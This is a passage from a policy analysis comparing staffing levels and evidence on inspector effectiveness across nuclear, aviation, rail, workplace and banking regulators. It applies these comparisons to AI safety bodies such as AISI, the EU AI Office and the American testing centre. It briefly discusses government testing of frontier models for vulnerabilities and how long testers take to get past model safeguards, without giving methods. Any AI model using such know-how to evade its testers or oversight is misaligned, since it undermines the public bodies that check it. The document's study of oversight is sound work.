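The severity of the worst possible accident explains some of the difference. A reactor accident can make a region uninhabitable, and governments pay for many experts per plant, including inspectors who work there permanently. But regulators are not sized in proportion to the number of people their industries kill. Road crashes kill more than 35,000 Americans a year, far more than accidents in aviation, rail and nuclear power combined, but NHTSA has the fewest staff of the four regulators. One reason is that many of these deaths involve speeding, drink or bad roads, which an inspector in a car factory cannot correct. Governments also seem willing to spend more to prevent one large disaster than to prevent thousands of separate deaths.

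The number and spread of sites matter most where staff have to visit them. More than half of the railroad safety office's employees are inspectors because the work requires visits to tracks, yards and trains. In fiscal 2025 the agency carried out 70,646 inspections and found 269,141 defects, according to Transportation Today's *Federal Railroad Administration safety fines increase 25 percent*. If the roughly 370 federal inspectors did all the inspections, each averaged about 190, or nearly one every working day.

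Machines can reduce inspectors' need to travel. The railroad regulator also runs a fleet of track-measuring vehicles, which covered 234,343 miles in fiscal 2025 and found 9,417 places where the track's geometry broke the safety standards. The programme's budget that year was $20.5 million, or less than $90 per mile. Railroad staff still had to repair the track and inspectors had to follow up the worst cases, but the same number of people could check far more track.

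New products create work for regulators before anyone uses them. Nearly a fifth of the NRC's reactor safety staff deal with new reactors, including designs that no company has yet built in the United States. The FAA has to write rules for delivery drones and electric air taxis while still inspecting ordinary aircraft. Applicants usually cannot start without the regulator's approval, so a shortage of reviewers causes delay as well as danger, and the delay gives companies a reason to support a larger regulator. NHTSA, by contrast, does not approve new car models in advance. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, and the agency looks for defects afterwards. This is a large part of why it can manage with 590 people, but it means the public may be using a faulty car before the government examines it.

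The FAA also delegates much of its checking. Its 8,452 designees, private individuals and organisations that carry out examinations or approvals on its behalf, outnumber the safety arm's own staff. Many of them examine pilots rather than aircraft, as 2,320 work in aviation medicine. Separately, 72 organisations, including Boeing, may approve some work using their own employees. The FAA needs staff to supervise all these people, and its workforce planners include the time this takes.

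An agency's headcount can understate or overstate the number of people who regulate safety. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has roughly 800 staff, about a tenth as many as the FAA's safety arm, although Europe's aviation industry is of a similar size. It approves aircraft designs for the whole EU, but national authorities, whose staff are not included in that total, do much of the airline inspection. The headcount of Britain's Office of Rail and Road overstates the number who work on rail safety, because its few hundred staff include some who regulate the railway's finances or monitor the company that runs England's main roads.

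None of these explanations shows that a regulator has the right number of people. The FAA estimates its needs by multiplying the average time per task by the number of tasks it expects. The result is the number of people it would need to keep working as it does now, which experts then adjust for growing fields such as drones. If inspectors have been rushing for years, the average time per task will be short and the estimate will be too low. Comparisons between industries have the same weakness, because every ratio in the table reflects past governments' funding decisions.

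### How far the comparison carries to AI

The AI bodies can look well staffed relative to the number of companies but badly understaffed relative to revenue, so people on either side of the debate over their size can choose the scale that supports their view. If ten companies develop frontier models, AISI, with about 115 people, has between 11 and 12 per company, the two main safety and compliance teams at the EU AI Office have about 7, and the American AI centre has 3 or 4. All three figures are well above those for American aviation and rail, though far below the figure for nuclear power. If the same ten companies earn a combined $100 billion a year, AISI has just over one person per billion dollars and the other two have fewer than one, which is close to the figure for car safety or below it.

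Comparisons of cost per person are less sensitive to such choices. The NRC's 2026 budget is about $347,000 per FTE, including contracts and overheads, and the FAA's safety arm costs about $241,000 per employee. The estimate of $350,000 per technical employee at the American AI centre is therefore close to what the government already pays per employee for nuclear oversight. Pay and benefits made up 83% of the FAA safety arm's spending in 2025, but an AI body that runs large tests may need to spend a larger share on computing.

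It is also unclear which industries to compare. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) searched all US federal agencies for useful case studies. It scored agencies on how many restrictions they impose, how many of their staff have doctorates, how heavily they fine the largest companies, and how often their rules mention risk assessment and uncertainty. The Environmental Protection Agency came first by a wide margin, followed by several financial regulators. The NRC, FRA and FAA were also in the top 5%, so they are reasonable choices but not the only ones.

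The scores depend partly on counting words in regulations, a crude method. The FDA received zero for assessing uncertainty, although it spends much of its time judging whether clinical trials show that drugs work. Anderson-Samways and colleagues offer the ranking only for choosing cases to study further, and it would be a mistake to use it to decide which regulator's staffing an AI body should copy.

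The small number of developers makes staff-per-company ratios especially unreliable for AI. If two new companies reached the frontier, AISI's ratio would fall from about 11.5 to 9.6 even if its staff stayed the same. Some of the work also does not grow with the number of companies. An AI body needs experts in biological weapons whether it supervises three developers or twelve, and once they have designed a good test they can use it on several models. A small industry may therefore need more staff per company than a large one just to cover all the subjects.

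Frequent releases create a different problem. A reactor can operate for decades, so an inspector who learned how it works last year still knows most of what matters this year. An AI developer may replace its best model within months. If ten companies each released four important models a year, the EU AI Office's 72 people would have 40 products to examine, or fewer than two people for each, compared with 14 or 15 for a reactor. Some knowledge would carry over from one model to the next, but the staff could not assume that old results still held. The FDA also reviews new products all the time, but it usually has about ten months to decide on a new drug after accepting the application, and the drug's chemical structure will not change after approval.

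The railroad regulator reviews positive train control, a system that stops trains automatically to prevent collisions and derailments from excessive speed. Railroads need its approval for important software changes, and it has 45 days to decide on each request. Between 2021 and 2025 it evaluated more than 200 requests to change these systems or their plans. A full safety plan often takes six months to review, and the agency hires contractors for some of the expertise. This work is a better precedent for AI oversight than track inspection, but a train control system has a narrow job and a clear definition of failure. Review time could also be a problem, because a developer might replace a general-purpose model before a six-month review of it ended.

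The biggest difference between overseeing rail and overseeing AI may be that rail has a clear definition of failure. The railroad regulator can report 269,141 defects because it defines a defect as something that breaks a federal law, regulation or order. Track standards limit how far the rails may be out of position, so a machine can find a violation and two inspectors will usually agree about it. AI has no settled standard for how often a model may give dangerous chemical advice, or how hard it should be to get past its safeguards. AI testers have to decide what counts as a fault before they can look for one, and companies can dispute the definition as well as the finding. Until standards exist, each test will probably take more expert time than a comparable inspection in rail or aviation.

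Inspectors in many industries already depend on instruments to find what they cannot see, so it matters less that nobody can inspect an AI model by eye. The railroad regulator, for example, uses ultrasound to find cracks inside rails, and its equipment found 161 internal defects and 8 broken rails in fiscal 2025. But engineers know what a crack of a certain size does to a rail, while for much of what goes on inside an AI model, researchers do not yet know which measurements would indicate danger.

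*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear technology. The works on domestic safety regulation were fairly optimistic. Several recommended a single outside body with a clear mandate and deep technical expertise to monitor AI from development to use. Some also proposed that developers show their risks are below a limit set in advance, as nuclear operators do. The same literature includes warnings that AI is software, changes very quickly and is mostly in private hands, and that there is much disagreement about how dangerous it is.

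Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful despite these differences. It provides concepts, shows which policies are likely to fail if governments copy them, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Borrowing a staffing ratio, unlike these uses, requires the two industries to be very similar. The NRC's 14 or 15 people per reactor are evidence that a government will pay for intensive oversight of a few dangerous sites when it takes the danger seriously. An AI body cannot use them to work out how many people it needs per model, because a model takes a different amount of work to examine and nobody has yet recorded how much.

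## Do more inspectors make an industry safer?

Inspectors usually make an industry safer, and companies may take much larger risks when a regulator loses most of its staff. But doubling the number of inspections may achieve very little if the extra visits go to the wrong places, and staffing ratios cannot measure either effect.

Comparing inspected companies with uninspected ones is also misleading. Regulators send inspectors where they expect trouble, so inspected factories often have more injuries than others even if the visits help. The comparison can also make inspections look more effective than they are, because injuries tend to fall back after an unusually bad year, and an inspector who arrives just after that year may get the credit. The most convincing studies use cases where inspection changed for a reason unrelated to danger, such as a lottery or an office move.

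### One visit compared with none

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that a random inspection reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied.

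The team counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the injury logs that companies must keep. Inspectors often make companies keep fuller logs, so an inspection can appear to cause injuries that it only revealed. In the late 1980s, federal inspectors fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates reported by very large factories then more than doubled.

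Levine and his colleagues found no sign that the inspections hurt the companies. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected companies had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they could have missed a real cost, because their estimate of the effect on sales ranges from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

The study was also less random than its title suggests. The US Department of Labor reviewed it and rated the evidence of cause and effect as only "moderate". The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew names, so they built their own comparison group from firms in the same industry and region that had gone two years without an inspection. Some of those firms may have been on the list, since inspectors had some freedom to skip a workplace. The sample consisted of single-site firms averaging 34 employees, which are very different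 from a large corporation.

A later federal study makes the result more believable. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran a programme that inspected workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, an account by Arnold Ventures, which funded the study. OSHA assigned some of these inspections at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries, or 9%, over the next five years. The same three researchers did both studies, so this is not an independent replication, but they found almost the same percentage in a different programme. Some studies from 1979 and 1991 found no effect, but they did not use random assignment, which separates the effect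 of an inspection from the reason for it.

### A regulator that lost its supervisors

In 1983 twelve regional offices supervised America's savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which were savings banks that mainly made home mortgages. That September one office moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas and quickly lost most of its supervisors. Texas politicians had wanted the move since the 1950s, and the official reason was Dallas's better transport links. The move was unrelated to the condition of the local thrifts.

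The office offered poor relocation packages, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. Only two of the remaining 11 worked in the field. They divided five states and almost 500 thrifts between them, although a few years later regulators considered three thrifts per supervisor the normal maximum. The office took about two years to recover.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared about 170 federally chartered thrifts in the district with thrifts elsewhere under the same rules. Congress had recently allowed thrifts to invest more in commercial property, land development and construction, where most of their managers had little experience. After the supervisors left, the share of assets in these riskier investments rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the district than elsewhere. By the end of 1985 the gap was over 7 points.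 Thrifts' capital, which absorbs losses, then averaged only about 3.5% of their assets, so even modest losses on the new loans could make them insolvent.

The thrifts' own reports understated the danger. Thrifts in the district reported slightly more capital than thrifts elsewhere, but they did so by including accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without these items, their capital fell by about 1% of assets.

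At the start of 1986, the other regional offices lent the district 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. That year, examinations more than tripled from 1985, enforcement actions rose by 76%, and staff referred more than 500 matters to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. The riskier investments of the district's thrifts stopped growing relative to those of thrifts elsewhere. This strengthens the case that the loss of supervisors had caused the growth, because an unrelated cause would have had to start when the supervisors left and stop when their replacements arrived.

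Falling oil prices do not seem to explain the increase in risk-taking, although Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district. Leaving out Texas hardly changed the results. Comparable commercial banks in the same district, which had a different supervisor, showed no similar increase. In a 2017 version of the paper, Kandrac and Schlusche also paired 167 of the district's thrifts with nearly identical ones elsewhere and found similar results. Still, only one district lost its supervisors, so another local cause remains possible.

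Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision led to about 24 extra failures and cost the government's deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. These figures are less certain than the change in lending. The extra risk raised the probability of failure by about 5 percentage points, from a base of 26%. Among 170 thrifts, that would mean only eight or nine extra failures, so Kandrac and Schlusche seem to have reached 24 by assuming that the nearly 500 thrifts in the district, including those with state charters, all behaved the same way. Either way, the failures cost far more than the salaries of 37 people.

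### Doubling the attention

Most governments want to know what they would get by adding staff to a body that already does some inspecting. The evidence on this is more mixed than the evidence on having a working regulator rather than almost none.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises banks through twelve districts whose borders date from 1913, so a bank can be among the largest in its district while a bank of the same size ranks lower in another. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used confidential records of how supervisors spent their time and found that the five or so largest banks in each district got at least twice as many hours as similar banks. They then matched these banks with similar but lower-ranked ones in other districts and followed both groups from 1991 to 2014.

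The banks that got more attention from supervisors had 15% to 25% fewer bad loans, and their earnings varied about 60% as much. They were just as profitable and grew just as fast. Hirtle and colleagues also estimate that 20% more supervisory hours go with earnings that are 9% to 10% less volatile.

*How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2020), by three of the same researchers and a colleague, reports that most of the benefit appeared when the banking industry was in trouble. In good years the two groups differed much less. Someone who evaluated the extra supervision after five calm years might have recommended cutting it.

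This study is weaker than the thrift study because it doesn't examine a sudden change in supervision. The leading bank in a region may have better customers or more loyal depositors, and matching may not fully remove such advantages. The records of supervisors' hours cover only 2006 to 2014, so for earlier years the study uses a bank's rank to estimate how much attention it received. The study also excludes the very largest banks because there are no similar banks to match them with. This makes it less informative about AI, where the largest companies matter most.

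Doubling inspections had a much smaller effect in India. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator that doubled the inspection rate for a group of industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random within this group. These plants complied with pollution limits only slightly more often than plants outside the group.

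### Choosing where to inspect

The Indian regulator was already good at choosing where to send its inspectors. When it chose freely, it visited half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit the plants it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on random visits than on visits the regulator chose. Using a statistical model based on the experiment, Duflo and her colleagues estimate that an inspection reduced pollution three times as much when the regulator chose the plant as when a lottery did. At that rate, a regulator that inspected at random would need about three times as many visits for the same result.

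This helps to explain why random inspections worked in California but hardly at all in India. Cal/OSHA selected workplaces only from dangerous industries, so even a random visit was likely to reach one with something to fix. The California study also compared firms that had one visit with firms that had gone at least two years without any. In India, the regulator was already visiting the worst plants often, and the experiment added visits to plants the regulator had mostly decided to leave alone.

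Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had used machine learning to find the workplaces where a visit would help most. Sending inspectors to the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many. This is encouraging because injuries are much easier to predict than a manager's response to an inspector. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), the same researchers urged OSHA to adopt the method.

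But a regulator can only target what it knows about. Duflo and her colleagues found that the Indian regulator chose which plants to inspect much better than chance, but had poor information on how much each one polluted. They also found that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Inspectors who visit only suspected offenders won't find the violations they don't suspect, so it makes sense to keep some random inspections even if each one prevents less harm.

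### Skill, and what happens after a finding

None of these studies varied inspectors' skill while keeping their number the same, so the evidence on skill is indirect. Hirtle and her colleagues could count supervisors' hours but not judge how well they used them. Extra supervision reduced bad loans in every category except consumer lending. They suggest that this is because banks make consumer loans largely by credit score, which leaves less for an experienced supervisor to notice. If they are right, much of the value of supervision comes from judgement, and extra hours from supervisors who lack it would achieve less.

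The thrift office also had trouble replacing judgement. Before the move, its president warned that supervisory skills were "not routinely available in any job market", and he was right. In the year after the move, the proportion of trainees among the district's examiners was about twice the national average. The 250 people who came to help in 1986 had no inside knowledge of the local thrifts, but many had done this kind of work before, and that experience seems to have been enough to stop the rise in risk.

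The kind of staff mattered as well. Thrift examiners worked for the national board in Washington and checked the accounts for technical violations, but they could not ask a thrift to correct anything or judge what its loans were worth. Supervisors worked for the regional office and could go to a thrift's directors to demand changes. Most of the staff who left because of the move were supervisors. Examinations also fell by 28% per thrift, and many became visits of less than a day, so it is impossible to say how much of the damage came from losing supervisors and how much from the reduction in examinations.

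An inspection also has less effect if nothing follows from it. In India, a random visit that finds a moderate violation gives the plant little reason to change if the regulator reserves serious penalties for the worst polluters. In the thrift case, the borrowed staff brought much more enforcement as well as more examinations, and Kandrac and Schlusche cannot separate the effects of the two. They mention a 2014 study of American bank supervisors by Agarwal and three colleagues that found no relationship between the number of examiners and how lenient they were. Hiring more people may therefore not be enough to make a regulator stricter.

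### The American staff cuts of 2025 and 2026

OSHA's recent loss of inspectors could eventually provide another test. Their number fell 13%, from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* reports a loss of more than 180 over the year to September 2025, which left one inspector for every 84,000 workers. Some of the decline came from ordinary turnover and some from a hiring freeze that began in January 2023, under President Biden.

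Hounsell (2026), in *OSHA Safety Inspections on the Decline*, reports that inspections also fell, by 20% over six months of 2025 compared with the same months of 2024. Fines for severe violations fell by 42%, according to *New Data Shows Trump's OSHA Performs 20% Fewer Inspections* (2026), a statement by BlueGreen Alliance, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts. Together, these figures imply about a quarter fewer such fines per inspection. OSHA may have become more lenient, or its remaining inspectors may have visited safer places. Either change would make it hard to attribute a later rise in injuries to the number of inspectors alone.

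There seems to be no study yet of whether the cuts led to more injuries. The national figures published in January 2026 put injuries at a longtime low, but they cover 2024, before the cuts (Mehta 2026, *Workplace Safety News*). Even figures for 2025 would show only a small part of the effect, because the benefits of an inspection build up over five years or more.

If each inspection prevents 2.4 serious injuries over five years, as the federal study estimates, then every 1,000 inspections OSHA fails to make would lead to roughly 2,400 more serious injuries over that period. The study covered workplaces with unusually many injuries, so this figure would be too high if OSHA cut its least useful inspections first. Comparing OSHA's local offices may give a better estimate, if some lost far more inspectors than others for reasons unrelated to how dangerous local workplaces are.

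### What carries over to AI

Nobody could repeat the California study with frontier AI developers, because there are too few of them. Suppose five of ten developers get extra inspections, each developer would otherwise have ten serious incidents a year, and the inspections prevent 9% of incidents, as they did in the workplace studies. The inspected group would have about 45 incidents a year and the other group 50. But chance alone would typically make the two totals differ by about ten. Detecting the effect clearly would take nearly 20 years of data, and far longer for catastrophes.

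Hirtle and her colleagues had a milder form of this problem. Bank failures were too rare in their sample to be a useful measure, so they looked at bad loans and unstable earnings instead. An AI body could similarly record how long its testers need to get past a model's safeguards, or how much testing a company finishes before a release. But banks have failed often enough for economists to know which warning signs matter. Kandrac and Schlusche, for example, used failures in the other districts to check that the riskier investments made a thrift more likely to fail. AI has no such record, so a body could improve on all of its measures without knowing whether it had made a catastrophe less likely.

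The thrift case is probably the most relevant to AI, though it is the oldest. The companies were moving quickly into a business they did not understand well, the losses were large and fell partly on the public, and supervision changed while the rules stayed the same. The thrifts took more risk without necessarily breaking any rule, and their reports looked healthier as their finances got worse. California and New York rely heavily on what AI developers publish and report about themselves. The thrift case suggests that this is risky without enough staff who can tell when a report is misleading.

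A small AI body could also lose its expertise in the same way. The US Commerce Department's testing centre has money for only about 30 to 40 people, so a relocation, a pay freeze or a few good job offers from AI companies could remove most of its specialists in a subject. Two years of weak supervision did great damage among thrifts even though their loans took years to go bad, and AI developers can replace their best models several times in two years. The thrift regulator could at least borrow 250 trained people from its other offices, which is more than twice AISI's total staff.

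An AI oversight body also needs to target its work, by choosing which models to test, for which dangers, and how deeply. It doesn't need to choose which developers to visit, because there are about ten at the frontier and it can deal with all of them. Extra staff who repeat a standard test on a model that has already passed it may add as little as the random visits did in India. The body will also have less evidence to guide its choices than a factory inspector has, because there are no long records of AI accidents from which to predict the next one.

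Percentages such as the 9% fall in injuries at small firms cannot be used to estimate how much another 50 testers at AISI would reduce the risk from a frontier model. All of the inspectors in these studies also worked for regulators with the legal power to compel companies to act, so even the best results do not show what extra staff would achieve at a testing institute whose findings companies are free to ignore.

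## What can a body achieve without legal powers?

A body that can only recommend changes can get most of them made, especially when a change is cheap or benefits the company. When a remedy is expensive, or the company that most needs it is short of money, the body may have to repeat its recommendation for decades, and governments have often waited for a disaster before making the remedy compulsory. The longest record of this pattern comes from the railways, where British inspectors started work in 1840.

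### The British railway inspectors

The UK's *Railway Regulation Act 1840* required companies to give a month's notice before opening a line and allowed the Board of Trade, the department responsible for railways, to then send an inspector. The inspectors were army engineers, and they investigated their first accident in August 1840, according to Warburton's *The Railway Inspectorate*. The *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* gave their accident inquiries a legal basis but denied them "any powers of interference in the affairs of any company".

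The Board could postpone the opening of a new line until it was safe. Once trains were running, the inspectors could only find the cause of an accident, publish it and recommend a remedy. In an 1886 debate, recorded in Hansard's *Bill 97 second reading*, the MP Francis Channing said that the only weight these recommendations carried with the companies was "their inherent reasonableness". After an accident at Cowdenbeath in Scotland in 1882, for example, an inspector complained that the company had ignored repeated warnings about its local branch lines and that fatal accidents had continued.

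By the 1870s the inspectors were pressing companies to adopt three measures. The block system divides a line into sections and allows only one train in each at a time. The older practice was to send trains off a set number of minutes apart. Interlocking connects signals to the movable rails at junctions, so a signalman can't give a clear signal for a route that isn't set. Continuous brakes work on every vehicle in a train, and automatic ones also engage if the train comes apart.

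Parliament first tried publicity by making railway companies report how far they had adopted each safety measure. The reports were not always true. The Somerset and Dorset Railway reported that it worked its single line on the block system, but a fatal accident revealed that an official in Bath was arranging by telegraph where trains should pass each other.

Most companies adopted the block system without an order. By the end of 1885 it covered 9,583 of the country's 10,479 miles of double track, or about 91%. Train accidents and other mishaps killed 76 passengers in 1874, an unusually bad year, and an average of about 20 a year from 1880 to 1885, even though far more people were travelling. The inspectors can't take all the credit. Sir Joseph Pease, an MP and railway director, told the House that the block system also helped traffic to flow, which gave companies a commercial reason to install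 it.

Ministers resisted compulsion partly because they feared that the state would become responsible for the railways' safety. After the Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879 and killed 75 people, Joseph Chamberlain, then head of the Board of Trade, warned against replacing the engineer's real responsibility with "the unreal and delusive responsibility of a public office". Ministers also doubted that the companies without the block system, which were mostly poor, could pay for it.

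Channing replied that the companies' responsibility put little pressure on them. Compensation for injuries cost them at most a halfpenny for each mile a train ran, out of running costs of at least 30 pence. The people tried after fatal accidents were signalmen and drivers, never directors. Chamberlain had come round to a similar view by 1884, when he introduced a bill to give the Board more power, but neither his bill nor Channing's became law.

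On 12 June 1889 a train carrying Sunday school children and other passengers stalled on a steep hill near Armagh, in what is now Northern Ireland. Its brakes were not automatic, so those on the rear carriages stopped working when the crew uncoupled them. The carriages ran back down the hill into the next train, which had left Armagh 20 minutes after the first under the old time-interval system. The collision killed 78 people and injured 260. The official report, quoted by the minister in Hansard, concluded that an automatic brake would almost certainly have prevented it.

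The Great Northern Railway of Ireland, which ran the train, used the block system on only 23 of its 518 miles. The minister confirmed in Hansard that none of its engines or carriages had a brake that met the Board's requirements. According to a question from Channing in Hansard's *Great Northern of Ireland Railway Company*, an inspector had told the company 11 years earlier that an automatic brake would have prevented another of its collisions. The national figure of 91% covered only double track and did not show that a company could be so far behind.

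That summer the UK Parliament passed the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, which let the Board order any company to adopt all three measures by a set date. It also let companies pay for the work with new debt that could rank ahead of what they already owed, as a peer pointed out in Hansard. This dealt with the old objection that poor companies could not raise the money.

Even then, the minister had to drop a clause on safer couplings because of what he told the House was "very large and persistent opposition" (Hansard). Wagons often crushed workers who had to step between them to couple them. Accidents of all kinds had killed 6,584 railway workers in 11 years, more than one a day, but Parliament did not give the Board power to make rules about such dangers until 1900.

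### Fifty years of recommending train control

The United States had a similar experience with positive train control, which stops a train automatically if the crew fail to. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can only recommend changes. According to NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019), the first accident the Board investigated that train control would have prevented was a 1969 collision between two commuter trains in Darien, Connecticut, which killed 4 people and injured 43. In 1970 the Board recommended that the FRA, the railroad regulator, consider requiring railroads to install train control.

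Congress did not require train control until 2008. That September, a commuter train near Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal while its engineer was texting and hit a freight train head-on. The collision killed 25 people and injured 102, according to the Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy*. Within weeks, Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which gave railroads until the end of 2015 to install train control.

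The railroads spent millions of dollars on lobbying and campaign contributions over the next seven years. Two months before the deadline, Congress extended it to 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that needed them, according to a University of Maryland Howard Center investigation published in Carrier Management (2026). The railroads finished installing train control by the final deadline of 31 December 2020. By then the Board had investigated 154 accidents that train control would have prevented (NTSB, 2021). These accidents killed about 300 people and injured more than 6,800.

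Those totals overstate what an earlier order could have achieved, because nobody could have equipped the whole network in 1970. The railroads' trade association blames the later delay on the complexity and scale of the technology, which was probably part of the reason. But the recommendations had been made for 38 years before the law passed, and the law then produced a result in 12 years.

Train control is an unusual case for the Board. By the end of 2025 it had issued more than 15,700 recommendations and closed over 13,000, and the recipients had done what it asked in 82% of the closed cases, according to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Even if nobody ever acts on those still open, recipients will have followed roughly two-thirds of all its recommendations, although the Board can't compel anyone to do so.

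However, the 82% figure counts easy and difficult recommendations equally. After a seaplane crash killed ten people in Washington State in 2022, the Board asked the manufacturer to improve its maintenance instructions. The manufacturer rewrote its manual so that mechanics would replace a small locking ring instead of reusing it, and the Board closed the case in April 2026, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. This change was useful, but it only required one company to edit a document, whereas train control required an entire industry to install expensive equipment.

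Recommendations about railroads have been carried out much less often than average. From 2015 to 2024 the Board made 81 recommendations to the FRA, which had fully carried out five of them, the lowest rate of any regulator in the Department of Transportation. The rate is low partly because recommendations usually take several years to close. The FRA says it is acting or planning to act on more than 70% of those still open.

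But some recommendations have been open for much longer. In 1980 a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in Kentucky, partly because the rail was badly worn, and the Board asked the FRA to limit how worn a rail could be. The FRA sponsored a study in 1998 that found such limits would improve safety, but it still did not set any. In 2021 an Amtrak train derailed on worn rail in Joplin, Montana, killing three passengers. The Board found that the limits it had proposed in the 1980s would have forced the railroad to replace that rail. The FRA had the legal power to set limits all along, so in this case the Board needed to persuade a regulator as well as the industry.

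Urgency helps a body without legal powers get its recommendations adopted when the remedy is simple and one official can order it. About five weeks after a midair collision near Washington's Reagan airport killed 67 people in January 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended restrictions on nearby helicopter traffic, and the transportation secretary acted immediately. In January 2026, the NTSB made 50 broader recommendations about the same accident. Six months later, its chair complained that the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the problems, partly because Congress had gone into recess without passing a final bill, according to an NTSB statement.

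### Expertise, publicity and the threat of law

Companies listen to an investigator who knows more about the accident than they do. In 2025 the NTSB recorded 356 improvements that companies and agencies made because of its investigations without waiting for a formal recommendation. The Victorian inspectors had less of this advantage at first. One MP who had built railways complained that some inspectors started with no railway experience and learned the job only after "blundering for a short time".

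This expertise depends on access, which the law gave both bodies. Congress charged the NTSB with investigating every civil aviation accident, so it doesn't need an airline's permission to examine a wreck. Parliament likewise authorised the British inspectors to hold inquiries whether or not a company wanted one. Both bodies had the power to find out what had happened but not to order a remedy, whereas AISI has neither power.

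Publicity can be powerful. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, began to issue press releases about employers that broke safety rules. It did so when the penalty was $40,000 or more, according to a presentation by Johnson (2022). Employers fined just above and just below that cutoff were probably similar, so which of them got publicity was almost random. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to measure how other employers reacted, and estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

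A release can achieve this because it affects every employer who hears about it, whereas an inspection mostly affects the workplace inspected. An inspection typically reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. After a release, other workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations. Injuries at those workplaces also fell, so employers were improving safety and not just their paperwork.

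OSHA's publicity was backed by legal power, though. Its inspectors had already entered the workplace and imposed a large penalty, and neighbouring employers knew they could be next. Employers also improved conditions only where they faced a threat of union action, which suggests they cared less about embarrassment than about what their staff might do. If AI companies respond in the same way, which no one has tested, the most important readers of a critical safety report may be the researchers they are trying to recruit and keep.

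Recommendations are also more persuasive when compulsion may follow. In the 1880s British railway companies often needed Acts of Parliament to expand. The Board of Trade sometimes held up their bills until they made their existing lines safer, though it had no formal power over those lines. Channing, who wanted the Board to have that power openly, called this "stratagem and obstruction", but agreed it had been very useful. A body cannot bargain this way if its government has ruled out new laws.

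### AISI and CAISSI

Neither AISI nor CAISI, its American counterpart, can compel developers to do anything, but AISI seems to have much more influence. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Developers have good reason to welcome this testing, because it can reveal a weakness before criminals exploit it. But a company that lists a vulnerability has not necessarily fixed it, and there is no public count of how many of AISI's findings led to fixes.

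The rest of the British government also listens to AISI. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the UK's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and helps regulators that have legal powers. If a developer ignored a serious AISI finding, the rest of the government would therefore probably hear about it.

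The American centre has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who leads its work on AI safety. It seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the administration used export controls to take them offline in June 2026, and its head was reportedly briefed on the models' capabilities. But Transformer reports that the centre was only "peripherally involved" in that decision and in the decision to delay and then approve GPT-5.6. Presidential aides, cabinet members and business leaders debated the Anthropic case among themselves, and the test results apparently had little influence.

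The administration had already weakened the centre. In April it removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models.

The halt removed the one form of pressure the centre could apply without anyone's permission. As recently as 1 May it had published an evaluation of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it had earlier reported serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which businesses could then take into account. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish again where possible, arguing that open findings help outside researchers and AI companies (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

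Some secrecy is reasonable. A detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers, and the government was setting up classified tests of models' hacking abilities at the time. But the centre could say how serious a weakness is, and whether the company has fixed it, without explaining how to exploit it.

Two former officials told AP that by November, officials at the centre were reporting informally to a White House office. Some people thought this would bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics feared the White House would soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. If the findings stay unpublished, outsiders will find it hard to tell who was right.

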